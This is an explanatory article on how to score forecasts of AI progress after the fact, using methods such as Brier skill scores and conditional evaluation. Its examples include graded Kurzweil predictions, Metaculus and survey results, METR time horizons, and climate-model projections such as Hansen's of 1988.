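# Checking forecasts of AI progress after the fact

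## What it means to check a forecast after the fact

A forecast is a statement about an outcome that no one knows yet. Checking a forecast after the fact means comparing it with what happened and measuring the difference. Meteorologists have argued about how to do this since the nineteenth century, and economists and climate scientists have methods of their own. Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), meaning statements about what AI systems will be able to do by some later date, are newer and harder to check.

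A forecast can be checked cleanly only if the forecaster fixed a date, a quantity and a probability beforehand. "Machines will soon program as well as people" lacks all three. Anyone could check the following forecast in January 2028: "By the end of 2027 some AI model will solve 90% of the problems in this test set, and I give that a 60% chance." Few people wrote down their beliefs about AI progress that precisely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models and checked by researchers, lists a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Without resolved forecasts, nobody can test whether events that forecasters call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

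Sometimes the quantity of interest had not been defined when older forecasts were made. In 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, introduced the time horizon, which is roughly the length of task that an AI system can complete. No forecast of that number from 2021 can exist. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) credits the idea to earlier writers, so someone checking forecasts can still look for the idea in older texts.

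### Measures of AI progress

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, so that researchers can compare models on the same test. Once the best models solve nearly every task, the score can rise no further. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years of release. A ten-year forecast about a single benchmark is therefore likely to come due after the benchmark has stopped being useful.

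Training compute is the amount of calculation a developer uses to train a model, usually counted in arithmetic operations. Many forecasting models start from it, although it measures an input rather than an ability. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a new training method reaches the same result with half the operations, each operation counts double.

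The time horizon attaches a unit of human work to ability. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, which take a skilled person anything from a second to 30 hours. One of the shortest is to pick out which of four files is a shell script; one of the longest is to rewrite a tool for testing stock trades so that it runs 30 times faster. Professionals did most of the tasks against the clock, and the researchers estimated the time for the rest. Each model then attempted each task about eight times. For each model the researchers fitted a curve to the results:

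probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, then the strongest model in the set, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Over those six years the horizon doubled about every 207 days.

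The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, gives each model a single score estimated jointly from many benchmarks. Researchers can use it to compare an old model with a new one even if the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

### Five ways of looking back

The kinds of check differ in what the tester holds fixed and in what later information could leak into the test. To illustrate them all, suppose a homeowner with an oil-fired boiler wants to predict how much oil she will burn in the 90 days between 1 December and 1 March. Her rule of thumb is 0.8 litres a day for each degree the average outdoor temperature is below 15 °C. Winters where she lives average 5 °C, so she expects to burn 8 litres a day, or 720 litres in all.

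In November she writes down her forecast, "720 litres, and a 70% chance of staying under 800". As long as she doesn't edit the note, its wording, date and probability are fixed, but hindsight can still affect how people read it. If she had written "a modest amount of oil", somebody would have to decide in March what counts as modest, after seeing the bill.

A **hindcast** is a prediction of a past period, made later by a method that receives only data from before that period. People in finance call it a backtest. Our householder could take her bills up to 2020, work out from those alone how many litres she burns per degree, and predict each winter since. Later information is most likely to leak in through her memory. She knows that the recent winters were expensive, and she may choose a threshold of 15 degrees over 17 because 15 gives the right answer. Hausfather (2017), in *How well have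 climate models projected global warming?*, describes the same risk in climate science. Modellers do not fit their models to the temperature record, but they have seen it, and it can influence their choices about how to represent clouds or airborne particles.

The meaning of "hindcast" varies between fields. The *Glossary* of ICPAC, a regional climate centre, defines it as a model run over a historical period without feeding in any observations. But climate scientists commonly supply the model with the greenhouse gases and volcanic eruptions that occurred, and such a run is closer to a conditional evaluation.

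**Conditional evaluation.** Suppose the winter turns out cold, averaging 2.5 °C, and the household burns 920 litres, 200 more than forecast. If the householder had known the temperature, her rule would have given 12.5 × 0.8 × 90 = 900 litres, a miss of only 20. Conditional evaluation judges a forecasting model in this way, keeping its rule fixed and replacing its assumed inputs with the actual ones or adjusting for the difference. Because the test deliberately uses information that wasn't available in November, a good result supports the rule but leaves open whether anyone could have forecast the oil bill then. A tester who can choose which inputs to correct could also excuse a bad forecast by correcting only the ones that help.

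In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, published a central projection of global warming. Hausfather found that it projected about 17% more warming between 1970 and 2016 than thermometers recorded. He attributes most of the excess to the IPCC assuming more growth in carbon dioxide than occurred.

An **initialised prediction** starts from the observed state of the system at a given date, not from the model's typical state. The householder might want to predict how much oil will be left in her tank on 1 March. The tank usually holds 1,500 litres at the start of December, and she uses 720 by March in an average winter, which would leave 780. This year the gauge reads 1,300, so starting from that reading she predicts 580. The IPCC's *Glossary* similarly distinguishes a climate prediction, which starts from a particular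 state of the climate, from a climate projection, which shows the response to an assumed scenario of emissions. When a tester repeats an initialised prediction for a past date, the main risk is that the starting state includes information learned later. For example, if a repairman found in January that the gauge had been sticking, a corrected starting value would use information that nobody had on 1 December.

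**Pastcast.** A pastcast is a judgement about a past question by a person or language model kept from knowing the answer. The tester sets the question and the evidence, and the person or model makes the judgement today. For example, the householder could ask her brother, who lives abroad and has not seen the bill, how likely she was to burn more than 800 litres. She would give him only her bills up to November and that month's weather outlook. He may still pick up hints of the answer from a half-remembered news report about frozen pipes, or from the fact that his sister is asking.

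*Introducing Pastcasting* announces a website where people practise forecasting on questions that have already been resolved. As a precaution, the site's search tool returns only pages from before the chosen date, and it can fetch archived copies because a page may change after it first appears. Users are also asked to skip any question whose answer they know, but the site relies on their honesty. One early user looked at 30 questions and found that two gave the answer in their descriptions. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* page describes a larger test of this kind for AI systems, with 1,907 questions and a frozen snapshot of the internet, although a language model may also have picked up answers in training.

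### Scoring

The usual score for probabilities comes from a weather forecaster. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters were tailoring what they said to the marking scheme, and he looked for a score that would give them no reason to. In today's usual form for yes-or-no questions, the Brier score is the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The householder's 70% would have earned 0.09 in a mild winter, and in the cold one it earned 0.49. Somebody who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

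A forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes. Suppose she believes an event has probability q and states p. Her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Her choice of p affects only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q, so both exaggerating and hedging make her expected score worse.

A low score still does not prove that the forecaster knew anything. If an event happens once in fifty years, a person who says 2% every year will average about 0.02, which looks superb. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists who maintain a guide to these methods, therefore separates accuracy, which is closeness to the truth, from skill, which is accuracy relative to some simple reference forecast. The skill score is

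skill = 1 − (mean squared error of the forecast ÷ mean squared error of the reference)

A perfect forecast gets 1, a forecast as accurate as the reference gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative number. For probability forecasts, Brier scores replace the mean squared errors.

Brier's own example has ten forecasts of the chance of rain, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. On his original 0-to-2 scale, the forecasts scored 0.19. A reference forecast of 30% every time would have scored 0.42, so the skill was 1 − 0.19/0.42, or about 0.55. But hindsight can affect the reference forecast as easily as the forecast being tested. Nobody could have known in advance that it would rain on exactly three occasions, and Brier points out that in practice a forecaster would have to estimate the rate from past weather records. If those records had suggested 20%, the reference would have scored 0.44.

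The choice of reference matters even more for a quantity that grows steadily. Imagine an index of AI ability that stands at 100 and has been rising by 10 points a year. An expert publishes predictions for the next four years.

| Year | Outcome | Expert's forecast | "The trend continues" | "No change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 111 | 110 | 100 |
| 2 | 119 | 121 | 120 | 100 |
| 3 | 131 | 133 | 130 | 100 |
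| 4 | 142 | 141 | 140 | 100 |
| Mean squared error | | 2.5 | 2.5 | 807.5 |

The expert was never wrong by more than two points. The expert's skill score is 0.997 against a forecast of "no change", but zero (1 − 2.5/2.5) against a forecast of "the trend continues", because extending the old data in a straight line would have been just as accurate. Weather forecasters often use "no change" as their reference, which is reasonable for tomorrow's temperature. But almost any forecast of growth will beat "no change" for a measure that doubles every seven months.

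Four points are also a very small sample. The meteorologists' guide warns that skill scores are unstable in small samples and that a single probability forecast is hard to verify. One cold winter did not refute the householder's 70% forecast, since she had given a cold winter a 30% chance. Weather services collect thousands of forecasts a year, while a forecaster of AI progress may have only a handful whose dates have passed.

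### Three questions to ask of a study

Checking a forecast includes asking whether the researchers chose their method before they knew the outcome. Anyone who tries enough formulas on old data will find one that fits. In finance, for example, it is often easy to find a trading rule that would have made money in the past but loses money afterwards. The choice of measure raises the same problem. Kwa and colleagues built 66 of their 170 tasks, the ones that take a person half a minute or less, partly so that they could place models from before 2023 on the scale. This was sensible, but it means that people who had already seen how AI developed helped to shape the early part of the curve.

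A hindcast may use data that weren't available at the time. Statistical offices revise their figures, for example, and a hindcast that uses the revised figures has an advantage no forecaster had. The problem is worse for the time horizon, because no 2021 version of the data exists. The developer had also withdrawn some of the older models by the time of the study, so the researchers tested the closest substitutes and plotted them at the original models' release dates. A hindcast of the time horizon "from 2021" can therefore show that the trend was regular enough to extrapolate, but not that anyone could have extrapolated it in 2021.

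Hausfather values hindcasts because the tester can supply the true inputs, and forecasts because nobody can tune a model to temperatures that have not happened yet. A method that does well on old data is worth testing on new data, which means publishing its prediction and waiting. Kwa and colleagues published such a prediction, in which a naive extension of their trend reaches a time horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

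## Scoring predictions left in old texts and surveys

A researcher who wants to know what people expected of AI in 1970 or 1999 has to search books, articles and interviews, pick out the claims about the future, turn them into testable statements, and mark each one true or false. Knowing how things turned out can affect all four steps.

### From a sentence to a mark

The researcher has to decide what counts as a prediction and where it begins and ends. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 there would be "intelligent roads" for long-distance travel, but that most local roads would still be conventional. One of the volunteers who graded the book for Stuart Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) marked the first half of this false and the second half true. The statement is a miss if it counts as one prediction but scores 50% if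 it counts as two. The second half looks trivial today, though the volunteer wondered whether it only seems so in hindsight.

Scoring an old prediction requires deciding what date it set and what its words meant. "Within thirty years" can be a deadline or a best guess. Someone who knows that the invention arrived in year 32 may feel that the author was roughly right and so read the phrase loosely. The meanings of words also change. In 1999 a personal computer was a desktop or a heavy laptop, but a generous reader today might count a phone as one.

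To score a prediction that a device would be "common", a researcher has to decide whether one household in ten is enough. Ideally the researcher decides this before looking up the sales figures, but anyone who lived through the period already knows roughly what they are.

Several people should grade each prediction, because the spread of their grades shows how ambiguous it is. They also have to judge the world as it was on the target date. Armstrong's volunteers graded Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 in the spring of 2020, and Armstrong told them to judge 2019. Kurzweil had expected most teaching and most meetings to take place remotely, which was false in 2019 but true a few months later because of the pandemic.

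Some texts contain no dated claim. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, suggest extracting a testable claim from them. For example, the philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of a certain statement about itself. Armstrong and Sotala replace this with the claim that programmers of advanced AI will have to deal with problems of self-reference. The new claim is easier to test, but it is weaker, and so more likely to be true, and Lucas might not have accepted it. They warn that a researcher can use the same technique to flatter an author or make one look foolish.

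### Dated predictions of human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala used 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute had gathered from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with abilities comparable to a person's. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint if the author gave a range, the stated year if the author gave it a 50% chance, and the median answer for a group of experts. Some authors had given a date only for AI below or above human level, and he used those dates without adjusting them.

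The predictions varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular theories about them. The first is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying of old age. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases, and in only 12 of these was the predicted date within five years of the predictor's expected death. The second theory, that people always predict AI is about twenty years away, fit the predictions better. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 fell between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33.

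They also looked at the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed, and found much the same pattern of waiting times as in the rest. They took this to suggest that newer predictions might suffer from the same errors. But nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so a prediction could be settled by then only by failing. Somebody who said in 1970 that AI would arrive in 2030 could not appear among the failures, however poor the reasoning. Fifteen failures out of 15 is therefore not an error rate, and the failed group could include only people who had named early dates.

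The best-known finding of Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each prediction was justified, with "expert authority" as one of the options. An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore be counted as a non-expert, and Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding rested on an error.

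Armstrong then divided the predictions again by who made them. Among people working specifically on artificial general intelligence, 54% of predictions were for dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers, 47% among futurists and 13% among everyone else. The groups are small, but they seem to differ. After the correction, every group except the last still favored dates a couple of decades away. Anyone could find the mistake because Armstrong and Sotala had published their data, which is a good reason to expect anyone who grades old predictions to publish theirs.

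### Kurzweil's marks and other people's

Kurzweil's book is unusually easy to grade because he attached years to his claims. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) marked 115 of 147 predictions for 2009 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He combines the first two groups for a success rate of 86%.

Armstrong divided the same part of the book into 172 statements. Nine volunteers rated them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. A second group did the same on Youtopia, a website where people earned points for good deeds. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019, and 34 people gave 3,078 ratings. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the totals.

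| Who did the marking | Target year | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% (another 12% partly correct) |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

Kurzweil divided the text differently, but this explains little of the gap. Even if all 25 extra statements on Armstrong's list were false, Kurzweil's 127 successes would still be 74% of the 172 statements. The undecided marks don't explain the gap either, since leaving them out raises the nine volunteers' figure only from 42% to 48%.

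Most of the difference comes from how Kurzweil interprets his own predictions. He had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct, citing phones carried in pockets, music players clipped to sleeves, and a range of jackets with up to 24 pockets for gadgets. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. He marked this "essentially correct" after counting the printer on the desk, and added that processors with several cores would soon take the total past twelve. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* objected that a multi-core processor is still one computer.

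He is also lenient about dates. He had expected the fastest supercomputer of 2009 to perform 20 quadrillion operations a second, and he defended this prediction by pointing out that IBM was building such a machine for 2012. He argues that his critics thought him wrong by decades or centuries, so a few years hardly matter. He applies the same argument to his bet that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. If one passes in 2033, he says, he will have lost the money but his vision will have been essentially correct. This reasoning doesn't help readers judge how far to trust his dates, though it may be a fair way to compare two views of the future. It also makes most of his predictions very hard to prove wrong, since many of them describe a technology that will stay in use once it arrives, and without a deadline a late arrival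 still counts as a success.

The volunteers could also have been wrong. Some may not have known about products that existed in 2009, and they may have read Kurzweil's unclear predictions less charitably than he did. A reader suggested testing this by showing the volunteers Kurzweil's arguments and counting how many marks they changed.

The volunteers often disagreed with each other too. On the five-point scale, the marks for a single statement about 2019 had an average standard deviation of 0.97, where 0 would mean full agreement and 1.4 an even spread over all five marks. They agreed completely on only five statements, all of them false and several about virtual reality. They disagreed most about whether computers were so widespread that a student not having one was "rarely an issue". Some statements hardly made sense out of context. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 Predictions for 2019*, Armstrong's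 appeal for volunteers, somebody asked what Kurzweil could have meant by a sentence about employees spending much of their working time learning.

Kurzweil had a financial interest in the result. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* points out that his businesses, including a school that charged $15,000 for a nine-day course, depended on the credibility of his vision. But other futurists with less at stake have graded themselves just as generously. *More on Technological Forecasting Accuracy* reviews forecasts for 2025 that its author helped to make in the 1990s, and judges 66% of them correct and another 22% essentially correct.

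Measuring skill requires a reference forecast, and none of these percentages is compared with one. An author can raise a percentage by making safe predictions or by predicting the same trend many times. For example, the statement about 2019 that the volunteers judged most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue. If computers keep getting faster, predictions about laptops, supercomputers and speech recognition may all come true together, which is closer to one success than three. Armstrong thought that even 30% was far better than chance because many of the claims were so specific, but he had no way to work out what score to expect from chance. One reader had noted in the margins of his copy of the book, while at school, which predictions he agreed with. Notes like those would make a good reference forecast if he could find the copy.

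### Which texts get graded

Researchers can only grade texts that somebody kept and remembered, and people sometimes remember a text because of a later event. The designer Buckminster Fuller said in an interview that the world would adopt an accounting system that treated wealth as energy. Some people now say that he predicted Bitcoin, since computers use energy to produce it. The blogger Dan Luu listened to the whole interview, in which Fuller also predicted that we would send people by radio. Luu reports in *Futurist Predictions* that Bitcoin does not fit Fuller's description.

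To avoid choosing his own examples, Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. None of them did well. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%, while several others had been too vague to score or had written mostly about dates still to come. For comparison, he picked some good forecasters from memory, including the programmer Steve Yegge, whom he scored at 50%. Luu concludes that the better forecasters knew their subjects in depth and learned from their mistakes. This is plausible, but he picked these people because he remembered them being right, and he acknowledges that this could bias the comparison. He also gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, mostly for betting against other people's rash predictions. Such bets are often won, but they give little idea of what will happen.

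Luu scored Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%, using a Wikipedia list of his predictions that a magazine article had cited in support of the 86% figure. The two figures cover different sets of statements. Kurzweil also complains about selection by his critics, and mentions one who listed five supposed failures and only three successes. Grading every prediction in a book, as Armstrong did, avoids selection within the book, but the choice of book can still affect the score.

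Later reviewers may rely on the same few gradings. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, a reply to Luu, reports that the charity executive Holden Karnofsky called Kurzweil's record somewhere between fine and mediocre, based on two earlier assessments. His verdict and the volunteers' marks are therefore not independent.

Selection also affects what we think experts used to believe. The well-known public predictions made before 1980 put human-level AI too early. But when Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the 1970s, most of them seem to have thought it would not arrive by 2014. He surveyed about ten times as many people as had made those public predictions, yet Armstrong and Sotala's data set apparently includes his survey as a single prediction. People who expect a breakthrough soon have more reason to write a book about it than people who expect little to happen, so a collection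 of published predictions can make a whole profession look rash.

### Predictions recorded in advance

If somebody writes down a full set of questions before the outcomes are known, nobody can drop the embarrassing ones later. The roboticist Rodney Brooks did this alone on 1 January 2018, when he published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel with dates running up to 2050. *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019) is the first of his yearly reviews of them. The questions and dates are fixed, but Brooks still judges the outcomes himself.

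Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from many people, ran a larger exercise with prize money. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned it in 2019. The questions covered developments six months to more than six years ahead, and by June 2023, 69 of the 111 had clear answers. Each forecast spreads its probability over a range of values, so a simple test for bias is to measure, for each question, the share of the probability that lay below the true answer. If the forecasters have no bias, these shares will be evenly spread between 0% and 100%. If the shares are mostly high, the forecasts tended to be too low.

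The forecasts showed no sign of bias across the 69 questions as a whole, but the forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated the economic measures, though this could be chance. Some of the questions were poor guides to AI progress. One series was about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and some paper counts may have depended more on conference deadlines than on growth.

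About 70% of the forecasts did better than spreading the probability evenly over all the permitted values. That is a better result than it may seem, because even a perfect forecast sometimes does worse than an even spread. For the total of two dice, for example, an even spread gives each of the 11 possible totals a 9% chance. The perfect forecast gives more than that only to totals from 5 to 9, which come up 24 times in 36, so it would beat the even spread only two times in three.

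In December 2024 the AI Digest, a website about AI, opened a survey on what would happen in 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results from 421 people, most of whom found the survey through social media or the Digest's newsletter. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so they were hardly typical of the public or of economists. The revenue question covered the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, meaning one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

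| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast rise ÷ actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.77 |
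| Annualised revenue | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 0.44 |

The last column divides the rise the median forecaster expected by the rise that occurred, so a figure below 1 means progress was faster than expected. The SWE-bench forecast was only seven points too high, but it was a large miss on this measure because the score had so little room left to rise.

The respondents had some reasonable arguments for their wrong answers. For Cybench, many thought that AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores in hacking. For SWE-bench, some argued that scores rise quickly once they pass the middle of the scale, as they had on other benchmarks.

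Part of the revenue miss came from the survey question, because its starting figure included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of the year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would give about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains less than half of the miss. Revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8, much faster than most respondents expected.

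The survey also included questions on whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of how dangerous its models were in each of four fields. OpenAI dropped one field, persuasion, from its scheme in April 2025, so nobody could score that question. It raised the other three ratings. The median respondent had put the chance of this at 60% for computer security, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. The Brier score for those three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, but three questions are far too few to show a real difference.

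Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. About 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench contained it, but only 70% of those for Cybench and 58% of those for revenue. Well over a hundred people gave ranges for each question, but this is weaker evidence than the number suggests because they were all forecasting the same event. A single surprise in the revenue figures could make most of their ranges miss.

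Even after a forecast is recorded, someone still has to decide how to measure the outcome. OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger model, soon after the survey opened, and the organisers later updated some of the starting scores. For FrontierMath, they used OpenAI's own figure for o3 as the starting score, but the final result came from Epoch AI's tests, which tend to give lower scores. The maintainers of OSWorld changed most of its tasks in July 2025. The RE-Bench result came from five of the seven tasks.

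### The direction of the errors

People who look back on AI often say that it has moved faster than anyone expected. For example, Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that "capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect". A related view is that forecasters underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate how useful AI will be in the real world.

The Metaculus tournament fits both views fairly well. But an earlier review, from 2021, of 64 resolved AI questions on the same site found weak evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast was too low for Cybench and OSWorld, too high for SWE-bench and nearly right for the other two benchmarks. The biggest underestimate was for revenue, the survey's most direct measure of practical use.

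Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who built the Bio Anchors forecasting model, came third among the 421 respondents. She reviewed her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had been too optimistic about every benchmark except FrontierMath, and had predicted about $17 billion of revenue. This is the opposite of the mistake people are thought to make, and of the one she thinks she made in earlier years, though she cannot check those years because she had not registered clear predictions. She briefly thought she had an excuse for the revenue answer, because she had misread the question as asking for the year's total revenue, which did come to about $17 billion. She then realised that the misreading made no difference, because she must have reached her answer by multiplying the starting figure, which was annualised. Without the written question and her recorded answer, she could easily have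 remembered getting it right.

The timing of a forecast also matters. Cotra submitted hers about a week before o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the o3 announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. A study that sampled only the earlier forecasts could have concluded that forecasters underestimate progress, while one that sampled only the later forecasts could have concluded that they overestimate it.

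So these records do not show a constant bias that one could correct by adding a few points to every forecast. They don't refute Grey and Segerie either, since their claim is only about what often happens. The survey respondents followed AI closely and mostly expected rapid change, and other experts may be more easily surprised. Epoch AI mentions a study in which experienced forecasters and biologists greatly underestimated how much language models would help people with biological work. Within the survey, though, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected them later.

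On 14 January 2026 Cotra published forecasts for the end of that year. Her median for the three companies' annualised revenue was $110 billion, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. She expected the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise from 154 to 169. She also listed five tasks that she was about 80% sure AI would be able to do, such as organising a child's birthday party for twenty guests. Where a direct test was impractical, she said she would rely on well-informed friends to judge the outcome, as Armstrong relied on volunteers.

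Her median January forecast for the longest 50% time horizon was 24 hours, against nearly five hours for the best model measured at the time. Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports her revision about a month later, after METR had estimated a horizon of roughly 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. She called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours by December. The January figure should be used to judge how well she could see a year ahead, and the revision should be scored as a separate forecast made with an extra month of information. Both may be hard to score, because METR's suite had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had already solved 14 of them at least once. METR's 95% confidence interval for the model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so without new and longer tasks METR could not reliably tell a 24-hour horizon from one twice as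 long.

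## Rerunning a forecasting model with the inputs that occurred

A forecasting model may be wrong because of its assumed inputs, the model itself or both. Conditional evaluation, which reruns the model with the inputs that occurred, is meant to separate these sources of error. The most thorough example comes from climate science. In 2025 and 2026, two writers did something similar with a well-known model of AI timelines.

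### Separating the response from the emissions

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) checked projections of global average temperature published between 1970 and 2007. They looked for papers that gave both a series of future temperatures and the carbon dioxide levels the modellers had assumed. They found 14 projections in 11 papers and added the main projections from the first three IPCC reports, for a total of 17. They excluded the 2007 fourth report from the main count because ten years is too short to tell warming from natural variation.

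The test of each projection covered only the years after its publication, up to 2017 or the end of the projection, so the modellers could not have tuned their models to the temperatures in the test. It assesses the trend rather than the temperature of any particular year, because the projections were not initialised from observed climate conditions.

Climate modellers do not claim to know future emissions, which depend on economic growth, technology and politics. They assume one or more scenarios and calculate the warming that would follow. Greenhouse gases enter the calculation as a forcing, which is an outside influence on the Earth's energy balance, measured in watts per square metre. If the forcing changes slowly and the deep ocean stays at about the same temperature, the surface warms roughly in proportion:

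ΔT = k × ΔF

Here ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in forcing, and k is the model's response, in degrees per watt per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds a forcing of about 3.7 watts per square metre, written F₂ₓ. By the time carbon dioxide has doubled, the surface should therefore have warmed by F₂ₓ × k. Climate scientists call this amount the transient climate response (TCR), "transient" because the oceans have not finished warming. Since k equals ΔT ÷ ΔF, anyone who knows the warming and the forcing over some period can work out the response they imply:

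implied TCR = F₂ₓ × ΔT ÷ ΔF

For each model and for the real climate, Hausfather and colleagues plotted temperature against forcing and used the slope of the best-fitting line as ΔT ÷ ΔF. They counted only forcing caused by people, because a volcanic eruption changes the forcing suddenly and the temperature does not change in proportion.

Suppose a model projects warming of 0.3 °C a decade, assuming that forcing will rise by 0.6 watts per square metre a decade. Its implied transient climate response (TCR) is 3.7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or 1.85 °C. If forcing in fact rises by 0.4 watts per square metre a decade and temperature by 0.2 °C, the implied TCR of the real climate is also 1.85 °C. The model's response to forcing was therefore right, and its projected warming was 50% too high because the assumed rise in forcing was 50% too high.

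### Hansen's projection of 1988

In 1988 the climate scientist James Hansen and his colleagues at NASA published warming projections for three scenarios. Scenario A had high emissions, scenario C had drastic cuts, and Hansen thought scenario B was "perhaps the most plausible of the three". Scenario B projected about 54% more warming than occurred by 2017.

Forcing in scenario B rose 27% faster than the central estimate of actual forcing. Hansen's carbon dioxide levels were close to the real ones, but he had expected more methane and more halocarbons, which include the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. Dividing the ratio of projected to observed warming, 1.54, by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model's response was still about 21% too strong. The wrong inputs account for a little over half of the error.

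Part of the remaining 21% arises because the model gives air temperatures everywhere, while the observations use water temperatures at sea. Hausfather and colleagues note that mixing the two lowers the observed trend by about 7%. Correcting for this would leave the response about 13% too strong. They lacked the data to make this correction for the old models, but even without it, the observations are uncertain enough that they count scenario B as consistent with the real climate.

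They also gave each scenario a skill score, with "no change" as the reference forecast.

| Hansen's scenario | Assumed forcing | Skill for temperature over time | Skill for implied TCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rose 97% faster than observed | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| B | Rose 27% faster than observed | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| C | Roughly constant after 2000 | 0.66 | 0.28 |

All three scenarios come from the same model, so the adjustment ought to give them similar scores. It fails for scenario C because the formula assumes that warming keeps pace with forcing. When forcing levels off, the surface keeps warming for years as the oceans catch up, and dividing that warming by a small change in forcing makes the model look too sensitive. Gavin Schmidt, one of Hausfather's co-authors, writes in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019) that it is "not totally obvious" how to correct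 for the forcing. He says that the choice of method matters little when forcing rises in a nearly straight line, but that the correction works badly otherwise.

Roger Pielke Jr., a longstanding critic of how climate scientists check their forecasts, objected in the comments under Schmidt's article. He agreed that nobody should blame Hansen for failing to predict emissions, but he argued that Hansen had allowed for that by publishing several scenarios. Anyone testing the forecast should therefore pick the scenarios nearest to reality and compare their temperatures with the record. Scenarios A and B had both projected too much warming, and Pielke thought both were close enough to use because their carbon dioxide was about right and the other gases mattered much less.

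Another reader replied by comparing the scenarios to a doctor's estimates of cancer risk for people who smoke no cigarettes, one pack a day or two packs a day. If a patient then smokes one and a half packs a day, that doesn't make the estimates wrong. Similarly, actual forcing fell between scenarios B and C, and so did actual warming.

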